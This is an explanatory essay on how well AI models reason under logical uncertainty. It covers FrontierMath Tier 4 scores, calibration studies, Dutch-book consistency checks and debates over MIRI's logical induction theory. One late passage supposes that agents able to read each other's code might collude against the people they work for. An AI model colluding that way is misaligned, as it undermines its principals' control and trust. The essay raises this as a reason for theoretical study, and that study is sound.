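FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Each writer spent several weeks on a small research project, then condensed the result into a question whose answer a program can check.

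The best score at launch was about 5%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The later scores come from QbitAI.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
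| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. At launch, all the models together had solved only three problems. Even if one model had solved all three and also deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have solved only 15 of the 41 unpublished problems in the new set, or about 37%.

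OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of it, including 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4. This access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch held back.

A model can score highly without proving its answers. QbitAI reports that the first Tier 4 solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. The benchmark therefore partly tests reasoning under logical uncertainty, because a model that relies on an unproved pattern gets full marks if the pattern holds.

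Results are more mixed on tests that require proofs. First Proof (2026), a nonprofit that sets research problems for AI systems, had thirty experts grade solutions to ten problems that October. Astra solved seven, and a program that calls Astra repeatedly and checks its work solved nine. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 and required a computer-checkable proof or disproof of each. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 3% of them, and four other models solved none.

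OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI could not have used a logical inductor to build the model, because the known algorithm is far too slow. In 2016, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers correctly expected that people would train systems to reason well.

### How confident models are, and how often they are right

Researchers can test how a model handles logical uncertainty by asking it for an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. The usual measure is *calibration error*. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of ten answers and gets six right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

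A model can get a perfect score on this measure without being informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches its overall success rate to every answer, right or wrong. So researchers also measure how often a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, where random guessing would score 50%.

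Kadavath and colleagues (2022) argued that language models "mostly" know what they know. This was too generous for hard mathematics. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), models given the problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad almost always claimed to have solved them, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded.

In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), one model was trained to reason at length using long worked solutions. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 9.67% to 65.7%, and its calibration error fell from 75 points to 24. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence would have risen from about 85% to 90%. Nearly all of the improvement in calibration would then have come from getting more answers right, not from becoming less confident.

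*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports figures for a smaller model that fit the same pattern. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems from 21% to 36% and cut its calibration error from 48 to 35 points. On the same assumption, its average confidence stayed at about 70%. The model in *Thinking Out Loud* did get better at ranking its own answers, from 70% to 81%, so some of the gain there was real.

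Stronger models can do much better. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on tasks such as filling gaps in proofs. Most models' stated confidence was off by 70 to 90 points. But at their highest level of confidence, GPT-5.2 was off by less than 1 point and Claude 4.5 Opus by 5 points. Accuracy and calibration tended to improve together, but not always.

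Easy problems can't show whether the best models are well calibrated, so unsolved problems are a better test. A model that gets nearly every easy problem right can look well calibrated just by assigning near-certainty to every answer. *DirEAG* (2026), which tests a way of correcting stated confidence, used mid-sized models to avoid this problem.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them until 1 September, with access to the literature and computing tools. Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that turned out to be solved already and five whose wording was unclear or left a loophole, leaving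 87.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |
| All | 87 | 9 |

On average the model gave itself a 62% chance of solving each problem, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it found nine. Its forecasts had a larger average squared error than a forecast of 50% for every problem would have. They were still informative, because the model gave a solved problem a higher probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof. For example, the problem it rated at 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

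The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose the problems itself, so it was more likely to list problems whose difficulty it underestimated than ones whose difficulty it overestimated. Asking for a hundred problems at 50% or more may also have pushed its estimates up if it could not find that many. But selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

These forecasts are a direct case of logical uncertainty, since the model was predicting the outcome of its own unfinished reasoning. It forecast poorly even though it settled nine conjectures that were open when it made the forecasts, so a model can evidently be good at mathematics without knowing its own limits. Computer-checked proofs support all nine results, although some assume a few geometric facts.

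### Betting against a model's forecasts

A second kind of test checks whether a model's probabilities contradict each other. Researchers don't need to know the correct answers, so they can use it on questions that nobody will settle for years. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models groups of logically related questions about future events and calculated how much guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting at the models' probabilities.

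Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and gives its not happening 60%. In their scheme the model acts as a market maker that changes its prices as the trader trades. A trader who moves a price from p to q gains log(q/p) dollars if the claim is true and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false, where a negative result is a loss. The best strategy here is to move the two prices to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader gains

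log(0.45/0.50) + log(0.45/0.40) ≈ −0.106 + 0.117 ≈ $0.01,

and gains the same if it doesn't happen. Paleka and colleagues counted any guaranteed profit of a cent or more as a failure.

The study used ten consistency rules. One requires the probability of "P and Q" to equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. Another requires the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 24% of the checks of the "P and Q" rule.

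Newer models still contradict themselves, though some do so only slightly. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about stock returns, with each question in a separate session. One set of answers gave a 40.00% chance of a return in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two ranges together. The first two figures add up to 78.33%. A trader who buys a third of a share in each of the separate ranges and sells a third of a share in the combined one is certain to make about 1.1 cents.

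The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could increase this profit tenfold. The inconsistencies are failures of logical reasoning, even though the questions were about share prices, because the relations between the answers hold whatever the market does.

Consistent forecasters also tended to be accurate in both studies, but consistency doesn't make a forecaster accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a model by having a simulated trader correct its answers. The model became more consistent on the rules the trader used, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved.

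*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), a single-author preprint, explicitly connects its work to logical induction. Dragonevskiy limits the trader to bets on a few related claims at a time, because no known efficient method can check a large set of probabilities for every possible contradiction. Logical induction also limits its traders, but by computing time.

The preprint also argues that ordinary training can produce contradictions. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who always asserts some claim and half from an author who always denies it. The first author writes 80% of the formal text, and the second writes 80% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 80% when asked formally and 20% when asked casually. A trader could sell the model a bet on the claim for 80 cents, buy the same bet back for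 20 cents, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts it perfectly. But companies train their models further after this stage, so the argument does not show that finished products must have this flaw.

Dragonevskiy then trained small models against such a trader. The trader's guaranteed profits from negation fell about a hundredfold, but in half of the runs the models became consistent by giving uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this. In a larger model, contradictions almost vanished, but its confidence rose nearly to the maximum on most questions, so some of the apparent success was overconfidence.

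### Why no test can settle whether a model meets the criterion

These checks closely resemble the logical induction criterion. Both treat probabilities as prices, and both depend on what a trader could gain in every outcome that logic leaves open. But a trader in a consistency check makes one set of bets on relations that the tester already knows, while a trader against a logical inductor can keep betting forever and wait for proofs. A model that answers 50% to everything satisfies several of the ten rules, including the one for negation. A trader who can wait for proofs would exploit this model, because it would keep pricing provable sentences at 50 cents.

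The calibration results can also be read as trades. Someone who sold one share in each of Sol Ultra's 87 predicted successes, at the price it stated, would have taken in about $53.70 and paid out $9. That profit is large, but the logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited profit. Any finite record of prices is compatible with the criterion, so a logical inductor could have made the same 87 forecasts, or failed every consistency check that anyone has run. A system that passed all those checks could also become exploitable later.

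The criterion is also hard to apply to a trained network, because the network does not define an infinite sequence of prices until someone specifies how it will keep receiving proofs and computing time. The same network could satisfy the criterion under one specification and fail it under another.

Finite tests measure something more practical, which is how much a trader could make on a particular set of questions with a particular amount of computing. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had wanted this kind of research in 2016. This research draws little on MIRI's result. Andrews and Sarkar base their method on a theorem about coherent betting that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937.

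### Does having the ability make the theory unnecessary?

The argument that deep learning made the problem irrelevant can be set out in four steps:

1. A highly capable AI system has to guess well about computations it has not finished.
2. Training gives systems this ability, so designers do not have to supply it.
3. Designers need a theory of an ability only if they have to supply it.
4. So designers do not need a theory of logical uncertainty.

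Soares and his critics agreed on the first premise. The second is largely true for finding answers and proofs, but less so for judging one's own chances. This gap does little to support the case for theory, since developers might close it with more training, as Dragonevskiy's small-scale experiments suggest. Soares's reply that heuristics fail when they approximate something unworkable doesn't support it either, because training has found heuristics that work.

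The third premise is the weak one. Engineers often need to understand things they did not design, and someone who has to decide whether to trust a network needs to know when it will fail. Whether a theory of ideal reasoning would tell them is harder to say. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that people disagreed even about how MIRI's research was supposed to help. They distinguished four cases for it:

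- **Incidental utility.** The research improves our understanding of some safety problems, whether or not it deserves priority. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory could reveal how an AI with a flawed way of making decisions might fail.
- **Deconfusion.** This is the case that Soares made in 2018. It does not require researchers ever to arrive at an exact theory.
- **Precise specification.** An exact theory would let people build at least one advanced system from the ground up and understand how it reasons.
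- **Prediction.** An exact theory would let people predict roughly what any advanced system will do, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

Deep learning most weakens the case for precise specification. The most capable systems now come from training, so a design built from theory would have to match their capabilities before it mattered. Such a design may still be possible, and Rice and Manheim note that Abram Demski expected people to produce one eventually.

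Of the arguments for theory, the one based on prediction best survives deep learning, because prediction becomes more important if developers rely on opaque networks. But prediction also requires much more of a theory than precise specification does, because the theory has to work for all systems instead of one. MIRI itself apparently never made this argument. Rice and Manheim found no researcher there who had, although some critics seemed to assume that MIRI was making it. Its main defender was John Wentworth, an independent researcher, who compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws governing individual particles but makes it practical to predict how large numbers of them behave.

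Critics doubted that any such theory exists. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support further layers of reasoning. Economists, for instance, can agree roughly on how individuals make choices without being able to derive a recession from it. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. If so, a theory of ideal reasoning might describe a trained network poorly.

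Rice and Manheim combined the conditions into a logical formula, in which MIRI's programme is promising only if AI safety matters, safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the cases for deconfusion, precise specification or prediction holds. The condition on machine learning seems too strict. Someone who thinks such research has a fair chance could still want a second approach in case it fails, and Rice and Manheim themselves report wide agreement that a mixture of approaches is valuable.

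The measurements provide the best case that logical induction is irrelevant. Ordinary statistics showed that Sol Ultra was overconfident by 50 percentage points, which nothing in the theory would have predicted. A user who had seen the results could correct for this by treating a stated 55% in this field as about 5%, and could spend money first on the problems that the model rates highest. If developers can find such errors by testing and reduce them by training, they can improve a system's handling of logical uncertainty without deciding what ideal reasoning is.

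The best argument for theory concerns problems that testing can't settle. A user can correct Sol Ultra's forecasts only because the outcomes are known, and only for similar problems. Testing helps much less with the rare or hidden failures that ARC hopes to estimate. A theory can also show that a flaw comes from the training method. In Dragonevskiy's example of the two authors, one can tell from the objective alone that more of the same data won't remove the contradiction.

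Theory may also help with systems that reason about each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, considers agents that can read one another's code. Such agents might cooperate in ways that people can't match, or collude against the people they work for. Predicting whether another agent will cooperate then means working out what a known program will do. A logical inductor is a precise model of an agent whose confidence in the answer changes while it searches for a proof. This is a current use for the theory, but the theory describes idealised agents, and someone would still have to show that trained ones behave similarly.

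The third premise is therefore false as a general rule, and deep learning has not removed every reason to want a theory of logical uncertainty. But deep learning has changed what such a theory would have to do. To help someone decide whether to trust a particular network, the theory would have to put a bound on that network's errors after a given amount of computation, which logical induction does not do.
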